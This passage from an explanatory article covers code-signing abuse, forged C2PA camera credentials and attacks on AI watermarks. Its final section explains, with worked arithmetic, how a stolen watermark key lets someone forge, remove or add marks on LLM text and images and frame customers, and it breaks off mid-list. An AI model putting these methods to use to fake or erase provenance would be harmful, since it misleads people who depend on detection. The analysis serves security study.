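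Revocation did not stop the drivers already in circulation from loading. Securelist, the research site of the antivirus company Kaspersky, said at the time that the first driver would still load without any warning, and that revocation only prevented the attackers from signing more. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that the revocation took effect from the date the malware was signed, which should have invalidated the signature. Perhaps VeriSign later backdated the revocation, or Windows did not check for revocation when it loaded a driver.

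### The Nvidia leak, 2022

In early 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole data from the chipmaker Nvidia and published about 20 gigabytes of it, including two signing certificates and their private keys. One certificate had been valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. The security specialist Bill Demirkapi pointed out that Windows still accepted the expired certificates for drivers, and within hours another researcher, Florian Roth, posted links to malware that carried Nvidia's signature, as Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reported.

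The cause was a compatibility rule. Hardware makers used to sign their own drivers with a certificate bought from a commercial authority that Microsoft had approved. In 2016 Microsoft began requiring makers to submit new drivers to it for signing. Applying this to every driver would have disabled a lot of older hardware, so Microsoft's *Driver Signing Policy* made three exceptions. Windows still accepted a maker's own signature if the PC had been upgraded from an earlier version of Windows, if Secure Boot (a check on the software that starts the computer) was off, or if the maker's certificate was issued before 29 July 2015.

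That last exception depended on when an authority issued the certificate, not on when someone used the key. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explained that an expired certificate issued after the cut-off would have needed a timestamp. Windows required no proof of date for an older one. A thief in 2022 could therefore sign a driver with a certificate from 2011, and Windows would treat it like a driver that Nvidia had signed in 2012.

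Files carrying the leaked certificate were still being found four years later. MalwareBazaar, a public malware database, has a search rule for files that carry the certificate but date from after the leak. The rule first matched a file on 7 March 2022 and most recently matched one on 19 March 2026. It has recorded only 45 sightings, and a file's presence in the database does not show that Windows would still load it. Sophos' *signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* described one malicious driver signed with a leaked Nvidia certificate that had since been revoked.

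Microsoft kept the exception for nearly ten years. *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) announced its end in March 2026. With the April update, Windows stopped trusting these older drivers by default, though those on Microsoft's list of reputable drivers may still load. According to Briefly's *Microsoft cracks down on old Windows kernel drivers*, Windows first runs the policy in an evaluation mode, which monitors drivers for compatibility problems before enforcement begins.

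### How often malware carries a valid signature

Stuxnet and Nvidia were famous cases. Kim and colleagues wanted to know how common the problem was among ordinary malware. They started with 70 million files that Symantec's antivirus products had flagged on customers' computers, about a million of which had signatures. They removed adware and other merely unwanted programs, then counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it on VirusTotal, a scanning service. This left 325 signed files. The strict threshold avoided false alarms, but it makes the study a poor guide to the total amount of signed malware, since a threshold of five products would have given 1,136 files.

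Of the 325 files, 189 had correct signatures, so whoever signed them had access to a real signing key. The signatures came from 111 certificates. To work out how attackers had obtained these, Kim and colleagues looked at what else each certificate had signed. Someone who gets a certificate by fraud has no reason to sign legitimate programs with it, so a certificate used for both legitimate and malicious programs suggests that an owner and a thief were using the same key. They found 75 such certificates and concluded that 72 had probably been compromised.

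The certificate owners' replies support this inference. Kim and colleagues wrote to 23 publishers, and all eight that answered said they had used the certificates to sign their own harmless programs. Five had not known of any abuse. One thought its key might have been stolen, because all its developers had access to the machines that stored it.

The other three certificates belonged to developers who had unknowingly signed malware. A virus on their computers added its code to programs as the developers built them, and the developers then signed and shipped the infected programs. The virus's code was therefore signed without anyone stealing the developers' keys. In Symantec's data, 180 infected developer machines corresponded to 93,016 infected machines in all.

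Attackers had also obtained 27 certificates directly from certificate authorities, 22 by posing as a real company or person and five through shell companies. One certificate was in the name of a Korean delivery service, which has no software business and so is unlikely to notice someone signing programs in its name.

Another 101 files had signatures that did not match their contents, most likely because someone had copied them from other programs. A copied signature should not make a file look trustworthy, since it covers the hash of a different file. To test whether it does, Kim and colleagues attached a copied signature from each of two expired certificates to five well-known ransomware samples, making ten files. Thirty-four antivirus products that had recognised the originals missed at least one of the copies, and the three worst missed eight of the ten. Windows detected the mismatch but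 showed only the warning it gives for any unsigned program, and the user could choose to run the file anyway.

The cryptography worked, but the antivirus products apparently treated files more favorably for having a signature without checking it properly. A photo validator that displayed the signer's name before comparing the hashes would have the same flaw.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions about revocation in a much larger study, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*. They collected 3.2 million signed malicious files, of which 1.3 million were malware and the rest unwanted programs. They required only three antivirus products to agree that a file was malicious, so the totals below are not directly comparable.

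| | Kim and colleagues, 2017 | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed malware files | 325 | 1,330,838 |
| Files with a correct signature and a recognised authority's certificate | 189 | 228,206 |
| Certificates behind those files | 111 | 11,797 |
| Certificates revoked | 27 (24%) | 2,072 (18%) |
| Revocations dated too late | 7 of 27 (26%) | 322 of 1,354 (24%) |

The newer study, by Zhao and colleagues, provides less evidence about theft than its size suggests, because it relied mostly on the reasons certificate authorities published for revoking certificates, and few authorities gave one. The researchers could attribute 238 of the malware-signing certificates to stolen keys, but could not classify 11,261 others. Malware signed with keys they identified as stolen was first detected as malicious on VirusTotal an average of 66 days after signing, compared with 25 days for malware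 whose authors had obtained a certificate in someone else's name.

### Choosing the revocation date

Once an authority knows of a theft, it has to choose the date from which the revocation takes effect. Windows still accepts files with a trusted timestamp before that date and rejects later ones. If the revocation date is after the thief first signed malware, everything the thief signed between the two dates stays valid. If it is on or before the date of the first malware signing, all the malware becomes invalid, but so does every legitimate program the company signed from the revocation date onwards.

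The authority often doesn't know *m*, because a thief may have used the key long before anyone found the first malicious file. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) also found that wrongly chosen revocation dates left signatures on malware valid, and that some computers kept accepting revoked certificates because they never received the revocation information. In the 2026 study, revocation dates that were too late left 2,792 malicious files with valid signatures.

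Knowing *m* exactly would be of limited help, because the owner usually keeps signing after the theft, and no choice of *r* can separate honest signatures from malicious ones made over the same period. Zhao and colleagues found that 78% of stolen certificates continued to be used to sign harmless programs. Realtek signed legitimate software both before and after the Stuxnet driver was signed, so a revocation dated to the driver's signature also invalidated all the later legitimate programs.

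Most certificate authorities now accept that revoking a certificate will invalidate legitimate signatures too. In 70% of the revocations that Zhao and colleagues checked, the authority had set the revocation date at or before the start of the certificate's life, which cancels everything the key ever signed. A software company can recover by re-signing its programs with a new key and sending customers an update. A photographer is worse off, because a new signature on an old picture proves only that the picture existed when the photographer re-signed it.

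Sometimes an authority cannot revoke a stolen certificate. It has to sign its revocation notices, and by default Windows accepts a notice only if it is signed with the key of the intermediate certificate that issued the stolen one. Once that intermediate expires, some industry rules require the authority to destroy the key. The stolen certificate's old, timestamped signatures remain valid, but the authority can no longer sign a notice revoking the certificate. Zhao and colleagues call such certificates "ghost certificates". Of 9,725 abused certificates that were still unrevoked, they found that 3,789 met these conditions, and one large authority confirmed that this was why it could not revoke a certificate they had reported. The number of ghost certificates will grow as more intermediates expire.

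### Keys that last ten minutes

Many of these problems come from keys that stay valuable for years. On 5 December 2026, attackers used two of HashiCorp's automated accounts to steal secrets from the systems that build its widely used cloud software. According to Aikido's *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk*, the stolen secrets appear to include the keys that sign HashiCorp's releases and the login details for its signing service, but Aikido had found no malicious release.

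Sigstore, a free signing system for open-source software, is designed to avoid long-lived signing keys that could be stolen. A developer, or an automated build system, logs in through an existing account and receives a login token. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The developer makes a new key, signs the program and throws the key away. Anyone who checks the program later needs evidence that it was signed during those ten minutes, either a trusted timestamp or an entry in Sigstore's public log.

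Even when this works, the ten-minute lifetime only limits how many forgeries a thief with a stolen token can make. Any malware the thief signs in that time will still pass signature checks years later.

On 3 December 2026 the security company Chainguard disclosed a flaw that removed the first limit as well. As Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains, one stolen login token was enough to forge signatures indefinitely. The flaw combined two features that were harmless separately. The first concerned public keys, which for this type of signature are points on a curve, as in the eMudhra case. When a program checks a signature, the only part of the calculation that depends on the file is *h* × *K*, where *h* is a number computed from the file and *K* is the public key. Every such curve has one point that behaves like zero, in that multiplying it by any number gives the same point. Sigstore accepted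 this point as a public key, for which the matching private key is in effect 0. This made *h* × *K* zero for every file, so one fixed signature was valid for all of them.

The second feature was the timestamp, which in Sigstore covers the signature but not the file. An attacker could obtain a genuine timestamp for the fixed signature during the ten minutes and reuse both with any file afterwards. Even after the certificate had expired, the timestamp would still show that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. An entry in the public log should be harder to reuse, because it also records the file's hash.

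Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. The fixes protect only people who install them, because the checking software runs on their own machines. NVD's *CVE-2026-54787 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a simpler fault in one of Sigstore's checking programs. The program did not compare the timestamp with the expiry date of certain long-lived keys, so someone could sign files with an expired key and the program would still accept them.

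Short-lived credentials also make the login more valuable to an attacker. npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, lets developers publish without a stored password by trusting a named project on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reported that some of those projects no longer existed under their old names. Anyone who claimed an abandoned name could publish new versions of the packages that still trusted it, without stealing a key or password. GitHub says it has released fixes.

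## Can a fake photograph carry valid camera credentials?

In 2010 and 2011, the Russian security company ElcomSoft extracted the secret keys from Canon and Nikon cameras and used them to sign altered pictures, which then passed the camera makers' authenticity checks. Newer cameras and phones protect their keys better, but researchers have made these devices sign fakes without extracting the keys.

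### The Canon and Nikon keys, 2010 and 2011

Canon's Original Data Security system, which the Associated Press used, added verification data to each photograph so that an editor or a court could check the picture, its date and its GPS position. On 30 November 2010, ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* announced that the company had extracted signing keys from Canon cameras and that Canon's own verification kit had accepted pictures the company had altered as originals. According to Computerworld, one of them showed an astronaut planting the Soviet flag on the moon.

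Canon's system combined the file *m* with a secret key *k* in a keyed hash, *t* = HMAC(*k*, *m*), and stored *t* with the picture. Unlike a signature with separate private and public keys, this hash could only be checked by computing *t* again with the same *k*, so the checking kit needed the secret too. The key was 256 bits long, too long to guess, but every camera of the same model used the same one. A forger who extracted the key from one EOS 7D could forge pictures from any EOS 7D.

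The key could be extracted because it sat in the camera's working memory in readable form. Another copy was in permanent storage, where Canon had only disguised it. Dmitry Sklyarov, an analyst at ElcomSoft, recovered keys for ten models and broke a newer version of the system. He advised Canon to do the calculation inside a separate security chip in future models and to stop its cameras from running other people's software.

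Nikon had a better design, but the private signing key was still in the camera, and ElcomSoft extracted it. *Nikon Image Authentication System* (Katalov, 2011), written for ElcomSoft, explained that the camera hashed the picture and its metadata separately and signed both hashes with this key. Nikon's checking software needed only the public key, so nobody could learn the private key by taking the software apart. Katalov listed nine affected models and described a single key whose exposure undermined the signatures of them all.

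ElcomSoft sells forensic software, and the announcements were good advertising for it. But Canon confirmed in *Alteration of image originality verification data* that its kits could wrongly verify retouched images as authentic. The notice gave customers a telephone number but no fix. ElcomSoft had first tried to contact Canon about three months before it went public.

Nikon admitted less. Katalov said that Nikon's offices in the United States, Europe and Japan had sent only a standard suggestion to contact the dealer. A July 2011 advisory from Nikon USA acknowledged that other websites had reported a vulnerability but did not confirm that it existed. The Digital Picture reproduced the advisory in *Nikon Posts Image Authentication Software Service Advisory* (2011).

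Katalov thought a proper repair would require Nikon to redesign how its cameras stored the key, create a new key, revoke the old one through an update to the checking software, and admit the problem publicly. Because so many cameras shared the old key, revoking it would also have discredited every genuine photograph signed with it. Katalov doubted that Nikon would do all this. He also pointed out that if a small company could extract the key, someone else might have done so earlier and kept quiet.

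### From the sensor to the validator

Each C2PA camera has its own certificate, and the rest of the process is also more elaborate than Canon's or Nikon's was.

Light falls on the sensor, which produces an array of brightness values, and the camera's processor turns these into an image file. A program in the camera then writes the record of origin. It consists of assertions, for example that a camera captured the picture at a certain time and place. The program computes a hash of the image, *h*, leaving out some parts of the file, such as the space where the record itself will go. It puts *h* and references to the assertions into a short document called the claim, *c*, and signs that with the device's key:

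*s* = Sign(*k*, H(*c*))

The device can then obtain a trusted timestamp for *s*.

A validator later checks *h*, *s*, the certificate and the timestamp. If someone has changed the hashed part of the image or the recorded location since the camera signed them, one of these checks fails.

The signature depends only on the data that reaches the signing program, so it is valid even if that data never came through the lens. C2PA acknowledges this in a document on the security of its standard. An attacker might feed false data into the camera between the lens and the processor, or photograph a high-definition television. The photograph of the television would mislead viewers even though the camera worked correctly.

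The document also assumes that attackers do not already hold the signing keys, and it excludes from the standard's scope attacks that bypass the ordinary security of other technology. Those limits are reasonable for a file format, but whether a credential is true depends on the camera's other software, which the forgeries of 2025 and 2026 exploited.

### How the Nikon Z6 III signed another camera's picture

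Nikon (2025) launched its Authenticity Service for the Z6 III on 27 August 2025, saying that users could now prove a photograph came from a Nikon camera. Within about a week, Horshack had disproved this using the camera's multiple exposure feature.

Multiple exposure merges several shots into one picture, and the photographer can choose the first shot from the raw files (unprocessed sensor data) already on the memory card. According to Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025), the camera accepted any raw file from a Z6 III, including one from another person's camera that had no C2PA certificate. Horshack merged such a file with a completely black shot, and the camera kept the brighter value at each point. Because black has a brightness of zero, the finished picture was identical to the other camera's picture, and Horshack's camera signed it.

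That first picture was a photograph of a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack". Horshack then wrote software that could encode any digital image as a Z6 III raw file, and used it for the pug image. In Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*, he explained that the pug was nearly monochrome only because he had not yet had time to write a proper colour conversion.

Nikon does seem to have considered images from elsewhere, since its launch notes said that the camera would not add provenance information to pictures edited in the camera. Multiple exposure has much the same effect as an edit, but the camera treated the result as a new photograph. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* suggested two simple fixes. Nikon could prevent the camera from merging shots that lack C2PA protection, or have it leave multiple exposures unsigned.

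### Why validators kept accepting the pictures

Nikon confirmed the flaw on 4 September and suspended the service, but this only stopped it from issuing new certificates. PetaPixel reported that cameras with an existing certificate could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service, which then deleted the certificate. A forger could therefore keep the certificate by not connecting the camera.

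Nikon revoked the certificates and also switched off its own online signature checking for all Nikon cameras, according to heise online. Other validators still accepted the fakes because they didn't check whether the certificates had been revoked. The open-source C2PA software could run this check, but it was off by default. When Horshack turned it on, his pictures correctly failed validation. He asked the developers to make the check the default.

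In November 2026, the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Settings reference* for its open-source library still listed the online revocation check as off by default. When the check is off, the library relies on whatever revocation information is stored in the file.

When a device signs a picture, it can obtain a statement from the certificate authority that its certificate is still good, and store that statement in the file. A validator can then check the picture without an internet connection, even years later, which C2PA counts as a benefit of the design. But a statement from early September could not include Nikon's decision, later that month, to revoke the certificate. It shows that nobody had reported a problem yet, which was also the case when the fakes were signed.

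Switching on the online check may not be enough either. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, the library uses any statement stored with the signature and contacts the authority only if there is none. To get the latest answer every time, an operator has to switch on a separate option.

The default is probably there because an online lookup takes time, can fail, and reveals to the certificate authority that someone is examining a particular picture. C2PA is concerned about a similar privacy problem, in which attackers use links in a file to trace the people who view it.

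Nikon had promised to announce when the service would resume. It was still disabled on 25 August 2026, almost exactly a year after the launch, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

### How a Pixel phone signed an AI image

Google followed the advice that Sklyarov had given Canon. Its Pixel 10 phones create and keep their signing keys in a separate security chip, the Titan M2, which is certified as strongly resistant to key extraction. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) also describes how Google decides whether to certify a key. The phone first has to send evidence about its condition, a process called attestation. This evidence shows Google's certificate authority whether the phone is genuine, whether it started up with an approved version of Android, and how recent its security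 updates are. It also shows which app requested the key and whether the security chip created it.

The security researcher David Buchanan published *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (2026) on the same day as that report on Nikon's disabled service. It includes an AI-generated image with valid credentials that identify it as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. Buchanan had also posted a video that YouTube labelled "captured with a camera", though no camera had captured it.

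Buchanan turned the phone into a signing oracle by taking full control of its operating system, which let him send requests to the security chip in the camera app's name. The key never left the chip, but the chip signed the data it received, and nothing in the request showed whether that data came from the sensor.

Attestation did not reveal the takeover because it mainly describes how the phone started. An owner who wants full control normally unlocks the phone's start-up software and installs a modified system. The evidence sent to Google then shows the unlocked state, and Google refuses to issue a certificate. Buchanan instead exploited a flaw in the phone while it was running. The start-up software was still locked, the installed system was still the manufacturer's, and the update date was correct. All the evidence was true, so Google's servers issued certificates to a phone he controlled.

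The intended defence is for Google to fix such flaws and then require the latest update before certifying a key. Buchanan objected that governments and phone forensics companies collect flaws Google doesn't know about, and are among the last parties one would want to be able to forge evidence. He also pointed to cheap hardware attacks, including the one he had used first, which cause errors in the phone's memory and work regardless of which updates it has. He thought most of these attacks couldn't be fixed in existing phones, although an update did stop his attack on one Samsung model.

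By the time Buchanan published, the forgery no longer required such expertise. Free software could take over fully updated Pixels, so anyone with a suitable phone could have repeated it. Buchanan said he had tested that software on the Pixel 8a and 9a, while Google had announced its security rating for the Pixel 10. But Google's account of the Pixel 10 describes evidence about the same things, and it is hard to see how that evidence would expose a takeover that happened after the phone had started.

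The rating was Assurance Level 2, the highest that C2PA's conformance programme has defined. As Lynch and Hanna present it, this level requires hard-to-forge evidence that a genuine app on a genuine phone holds a key in protected hardware. It does not guarantee that the phone remains uncompromised when someone takes a picture, or that the scene is real. They acknowledged that the security of any credential depends on "the integrity of the application and the OS", and that both need current security updates. Buchanan's image therefore contradicts the impression given by the phrase "highest security rating" more than it contradicts Google's detailed claims.

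Google says it is working with C2PA on future levels that move more of the protection into hardware. To stop this kind of forgery, the hardware would have to verify that the image data came from the sensor.

Google's privacy measures may make the damage harder to contain. Each Pixel 10 key signs only one photograph, so that nobody can link a person's pictures by comparing keys. Revoking a forgery's certificate would therefore invalidate only that picture. Google also avoids keeping records that would connect certificates to a user. These measures protect an anonymous photographer at a protest, for example, but they presumably also prevent Google from using one forgery to find others from the same phone.

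Buchanan said he had reported the problems to the relevant parties at least 90 days before publishing. On the day his article appeared, Google seems to have removed the camera label from his YouTube video, and he linked to another forged video instead.

### A signature and timestamp over nothing

The August image was already false when Buchanan signed it. On 2 October, he showed how to sign a picture first and falsify it afterwards. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) presents a photograph of a lottery ticket with the winning EuroMillions numbers of 28 August, and a genuine timestamp shows that the signature was made hours before the draw.

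He had in fact photographed a ticket that day, with other numbers on it. The C2PA standard lets the signer list parts of a file that the hash should leave out, and Buchanan listed all 3,995,383 bytes. The hash in the claim was therefore that of an empty string:

*h* = H("")

The hash *h* is the same whatever the picture shows. After the draw, Buchanan edited the winning numbers into the photograph. A validator that checks the edited file skips the bytes on the exclusion list, has nothing left to hash, and gets the same *h*. The signature covers the claim, which contains *h*, and the timestamp covers the signature. Both were genuine, and neither depended on the picture. None of the C2PA checking tools he could find showed a warning.

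The timestamp server worked correctly, since it receives only a hash and not the photograph. The Sigstore flaw of December 2026 had a similar cause: a genuine timestamp on a signature that did not depend on the file.

An ordinary camera app would not leave the whole picture out of the signed data, so a forger first needs to control what the device signs, as Buchanan did with the Pixel. With even brief control, the forger could prepare a supply of signed and timestamped blanks and fill them in months later, after losing access to the phone. The time and place in each record would be fixed in advance because the signature covers them. But the blanks would have genuine dates from before anyone knew of the problem, so a rule that accepts older signatures and rejects newer ones could accept them.

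The standard cannot ban exclusions because the record of origin usually sits inside the file it describes, and a signature cannot cover itself. In a PNG image, the signing program must also update a checksum, a short number used to detect accidental damage, after it inserts the signature. If the signature covered that checksum, the update would invalidate the signature. Video files can contain spare space that editing programs often overwrite, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's library leaves this space out of the hash by default.

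C2PA's specification discusses the danger, and the researcher Neal Krawetz had criticised large exclusions in June 2025 because anyone can alter the excluded bytes without detection. Buchanan added the case of a signer who chooses the exclusions dishonestly. Validators could easily reject a file that excludes everything, but partial exclusions are harder to judge because in some formats changing a few bytes can make a file display a completely different image. Buchanan proposed that the standard state which parts of each format a signer may leave out, and that validators enforce the list. This seems right, and most of the work would fall on C2PA and the people who write validators, because dishonest signers will ignore a rule that isn't enforced.

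### How much harder credentials make fraud

Defenders of camera credentials do not generally claim that forgery is impossible. heise online's columnist, who harshly criticized Nikon's mistake, wrote that absolute protection is impossible and that security is a continuing process. The columnist thought the Z6 III flaw had probably led to few fakes, because hardly anyone used the credentials yet, and suggested that manufacturers check one another's new camera software for such gaps before release, even if that delays a product.

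The comparison with 2010 supports them to some extent. Someone with Canon's key could forge pictures on any computer, in the name of any camera of that model, for as long as people used the system. Horshack and Buchanan each needed a particular device and a flaw that the maker might later repair. This makes forgery harder, at least for the first person who finds a way in. It becomes much easier once somebody publishes the software, as happened with the Pixel, and the added difficulty may hardly matter to a government that keeps its own collection of flaws.

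Camera makers are also working to block the easiest trick, photographing a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, which as of December 2026 covers only still images, offers a check that the subject was three-dimensional, not a flat display. This should stop many casual forgers. It would be less effective against someone who controls the camera's software, unless that person cannot alter the depth measurements before they are signed.

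heise online offered a different defence, which is that a signature is only part of the evidence. A photograph of the US president from an unknown person far from Washington has little credibility, even with a valid signature. The same picture from a well-known agency photographer who was standing outside the White House is believable already, and the signature adds to that. On this view a credential strengthens a reputation that somebody already has.

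Google's Lynch and Hanna want people to separate media that has verifiable proof of how it was made from media that doesn't, partly because research suggests that when only AI images are labeled, people wrongly assume everything else is real. But the more people rely on this distinction, the more a forger gains by getting a fake into the trusted group, as happened with Buchanan's image.

These forgers all started with a camera, phone or key of their own, and none of them altered a photograph that an honest photographer's camera had signed. Credentials can therefore give a newspaper that knows its photographers quite strong evidence that nobody changed their pictures in transit. If a picture comes from a stranger, a valid credential shows that some certified device signed it, but the stranger may have controlled that device completely.

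## What can someone do with a stolen watermark key?

Watermarking schemes usually use the same secret key to make a watermark and to detect it. Someone who steals the key can forge the watermark and test the forgery in private. They can also see which words to change in a genuinely watermarked text to remove the mark.

### How a key marks text

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the red-green watermark, whose arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. It works on tokens, but it is easier to follow if each token is a whole word. The system chooses each new word in four steps:

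1. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text.
2. A program combines the secret key with the preceding word, or the last few words, and uses the result to start a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same key and the same preceding words always produce the same lists.
4. The program adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green word, and the model picks a word at random, with higher scores making a word more likely.

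The bonus has little effect when only one word fits. After "Barack", the model will almost certainly write "Obama", whichever list that word is on. When several words fit, the model picks green ones more often than it would by chance.

The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the key to recreate the lists for each position in a finished text, counts the green words and computes

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

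*T* is the number of words in the text, *G* is the number of green ones, and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. People who write without the key use green words only by chance, so about *γT* of their words should be green. The denominator is the standard deviation, roughly how far the count usually varies by chance, and *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the expected number. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which about three in 100,000 unmarked texts should exceed.

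Suppose a text has 200 words and half the vocabulary is green at each step, so *T* = 200 and *γ* = 0.5. On average, 100 words would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07.

| Text of 200 words | Green words | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human writing | about 100 | about 0 |
| Weakly marked model output | 130 | 4.2 |
| A forger's text | 150 | 7.1 |
| Average marked output in the 2023 test | 159.5 | 8.4 |
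| Nothing but green words | 200 | 14.1 |

The forgery scores well above the weakly marked genuine text, so the detector gives stronger evidence that the provider's model wrote the forgery than that it wrote the genuine text. Average output in the 2023 test scored higher than the forgery, but a forger can raise the score by using a larger bonus, or by generating fifty drafts and keeping the greenest. Providers keep the bonus modest because a large one makes the writing worse.

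A forger can also mark very short texts. Sixteen words, all green, are enough to reach a *z* of 4, but a model writing normally would seldom leave a clear mark in one sentence. A very strong mark in a single sentence should therefore make an examiner suspicious.

In a simpler variant, the green list never changes. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes that list as the secret key itself. Anyone who stole the key would have a list of the preferred words and could forge the watermark by hand.

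### How SynthID-Text uses its key

Google marks Gemini's text with SynthID-Text, and Claude's watermark is a version of the same method. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method replaces the green list with a knockout tournament.

A program hashes the key together with the last four tokens. The hash determines a series of scoring functions, each of which gives every word in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1, effectively at random. In an example with three rounds, the model draws eight candidates according to its usual likelihoods, and it can draw the same word more than once. The candidates then compete in pairs. In the first round, the word with the higher score from the first function wins each match, and a coin toss settles ties. The second and third functions decide the next two rounds in the same way,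 and the winner of the final becomes the next word. The text still reads naturally because words that the model considers unlikely seldom enter the tournament. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds in their experiments.

To check a text, the detector uses the key to recompute the 0s and 1s for the words in it, then averages them. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

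Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares watermarking to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random, but someone who knows pi can recognise the sequence afterwards. They could also use pi to write down the moves of a game that nobody played. Similarly, a forger with a stolen key can produce watermarked text that the model never generated.

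The key is tiny. *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), published when the model-sharing platform Hugging Face added the method to its software, recommends a key of 20 to 30 random whole numbers. It tells developers to keep the configuration "stored securely and privately" so that others can't copy the watermark. Thirty numbers fit in a text message, so someone could take them out of a company with far less risk of being noticed than if they took a model's weights, which usually fill many gigabytes.

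The thief could produce the forgery with a freely available model instead of Claude or Gemini, because different models can share a watermark configuration if they divide text into tokens in the same way. The thief would need to know how the provider's model divides text and how many preceding tokens go into the hash. Those details are probably stored close to the key.

As with the red-green method, the forgery could score higher than genuine output. Using two candidates per match preserves the model's usual likelihoods on average, while using more makes the watermark stronger and the writing somewhat worse. A forger with the stolen key could presumably accept the worse writing and use more than two.

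### Testing, removal and false labels

Without the key, an outsider has to rely on the provider's detector, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend that providers watch for people who submit many slightly different versions of one text. A thief who has the key can run the detector privately as often as necessary. The thief can also aim for a score that is typical of genuine output rather than suspiciously high.

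An audit of Claude shows how little an outsider can learn about a watermark without the key. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) examined whether Claude's text carried a watermark at all. The published test found nothing in any of ten initial configurations, although Anthropic had said that the model was watermarked. A redesigned test on about 13,000 responses from three Claude models found a suggestive pattern, but the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. Someone with the key and the other settings could probably have answered the question with one long passage.

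A thief can also use the key to remove a watermark precisely. Suppose that each list depends only on the word before. Replacing one word can then turn both that word and the next from green to red. In the genuine text with 130 green words, one such replacement leaves 128 and lowers *z* to 3.96, just below the threshold. The thief can use the key to find which word to replace. An average marked text, with about 160 green words, would need at least 16 such replacements. Someone replacing words without the key would need more than 50 on average and wouldn't know when to stop.

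An attacker can also do the reverse and add a watermark to human writing. A person's 200-word text with 100 green words needs 29 more to pass the threshold. If every replacement turned two red words green, 15 would be enough. Finding 15 suitable synonyms is harder than this suggests, and under SynthID-Text each replacement also changes the scores of the next four words, but a computer can search through the combinations. The attacker could then circulate an altered copy of a whistleblower's letter, for example, and a detector would indicate that an AI had written or processed it. Anyone could compare the two versions if the author had already published the original, but if the letter was private, there may be no other copy that people trust.

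### When the secret is a pair of neural networks

Image watermarks often have no short key of this kind. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, which had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by then. It consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder makes small changes to the pixels of a finished image, and the decoder estimates whether those changes are present. The secret is therefore mainly the networks' weights, though a system may also have keys, for example to encode a hidden message.

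A thief with the encoder can mark any picture in one step, including a genuine photograph. Unlike the whistleblower's letter, the marked photograph looks the same as the original. In their own tests, Gowal and colleagues used the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners to mark 10,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of mostly ordinary photographs. The decoder recognised all of the unaltered images, and 99.98% after random changes such as cropping, compression and added noise. Its developers designed the mark to be invisible and hard to remove, which also helps someone who wants to discredit a real photograph.

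Google trained the system to fit each mark to its image, so that an attacker can't easily copy the mark from one image to another. This doesn't protect against a stolen encoder, because the encoder produces the right mark for each image.

Someone who steals the decoder can also calculate which tiny changes to the pixels raise or lower its score, then apply them until the decoder wrongly finds a mark or misses a genuine one. Gowal and colleagues concentrated on attackers who can only submit images and see the results. They considered making those attacks too expensive at scale more achievable than stopping a determined attacker who has the decoder.

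Some designs use both kinds of secret. In *Reject and Report* (2026), the owner of an image generator holds a watermark key and a secret network that summarises what a picture shows. The generator's own weights can be public, but running the detector requires both secrets, so a thief would presumably have to steal both.

### How a thief could frame one customer

A watermark can also carry a message. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the key, which the provider keeps secret, from the message, which might identify the model or the user. The partner version of SynthID for images can carry a 136-bit message, far more than it would take to give everyone on Earth a unique number.

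One way to identify users is to give each a separate key. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) tested this for text, using a detector that tried every user's key and selected the user whose key matched best. It identified the right user among 100,000 for half of the marked texts, at a setting meant to flag one unmarked text in a million. *The Stable Signature* (2023) tested a similar method for images and identified the right user among 100,000 for 98% of unmodified pictures. Neither experiment attributed a text or picture to the wrong user.

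The thresholds had to be strict because trying many keys produces accidental matches. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (Fu and Russell, 2025) shows that such matches become more likely as the number of users grows. Suppose each key wrongly matches an unmarked text three times in 100,000, the rate in the red-green example. If a provider tries 100,000 independent keys, at least one will match by accident about 95% of the time. With a threshold strict enough to prevent this, a match looks like near-certain proof of who generated the text.

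But these error rates cover only accidents. Many systems put the user's number in the message and protect all the messages with one provider key. A thief with that key could frame a customer as follows:

1. Take something that the customer generated and published.
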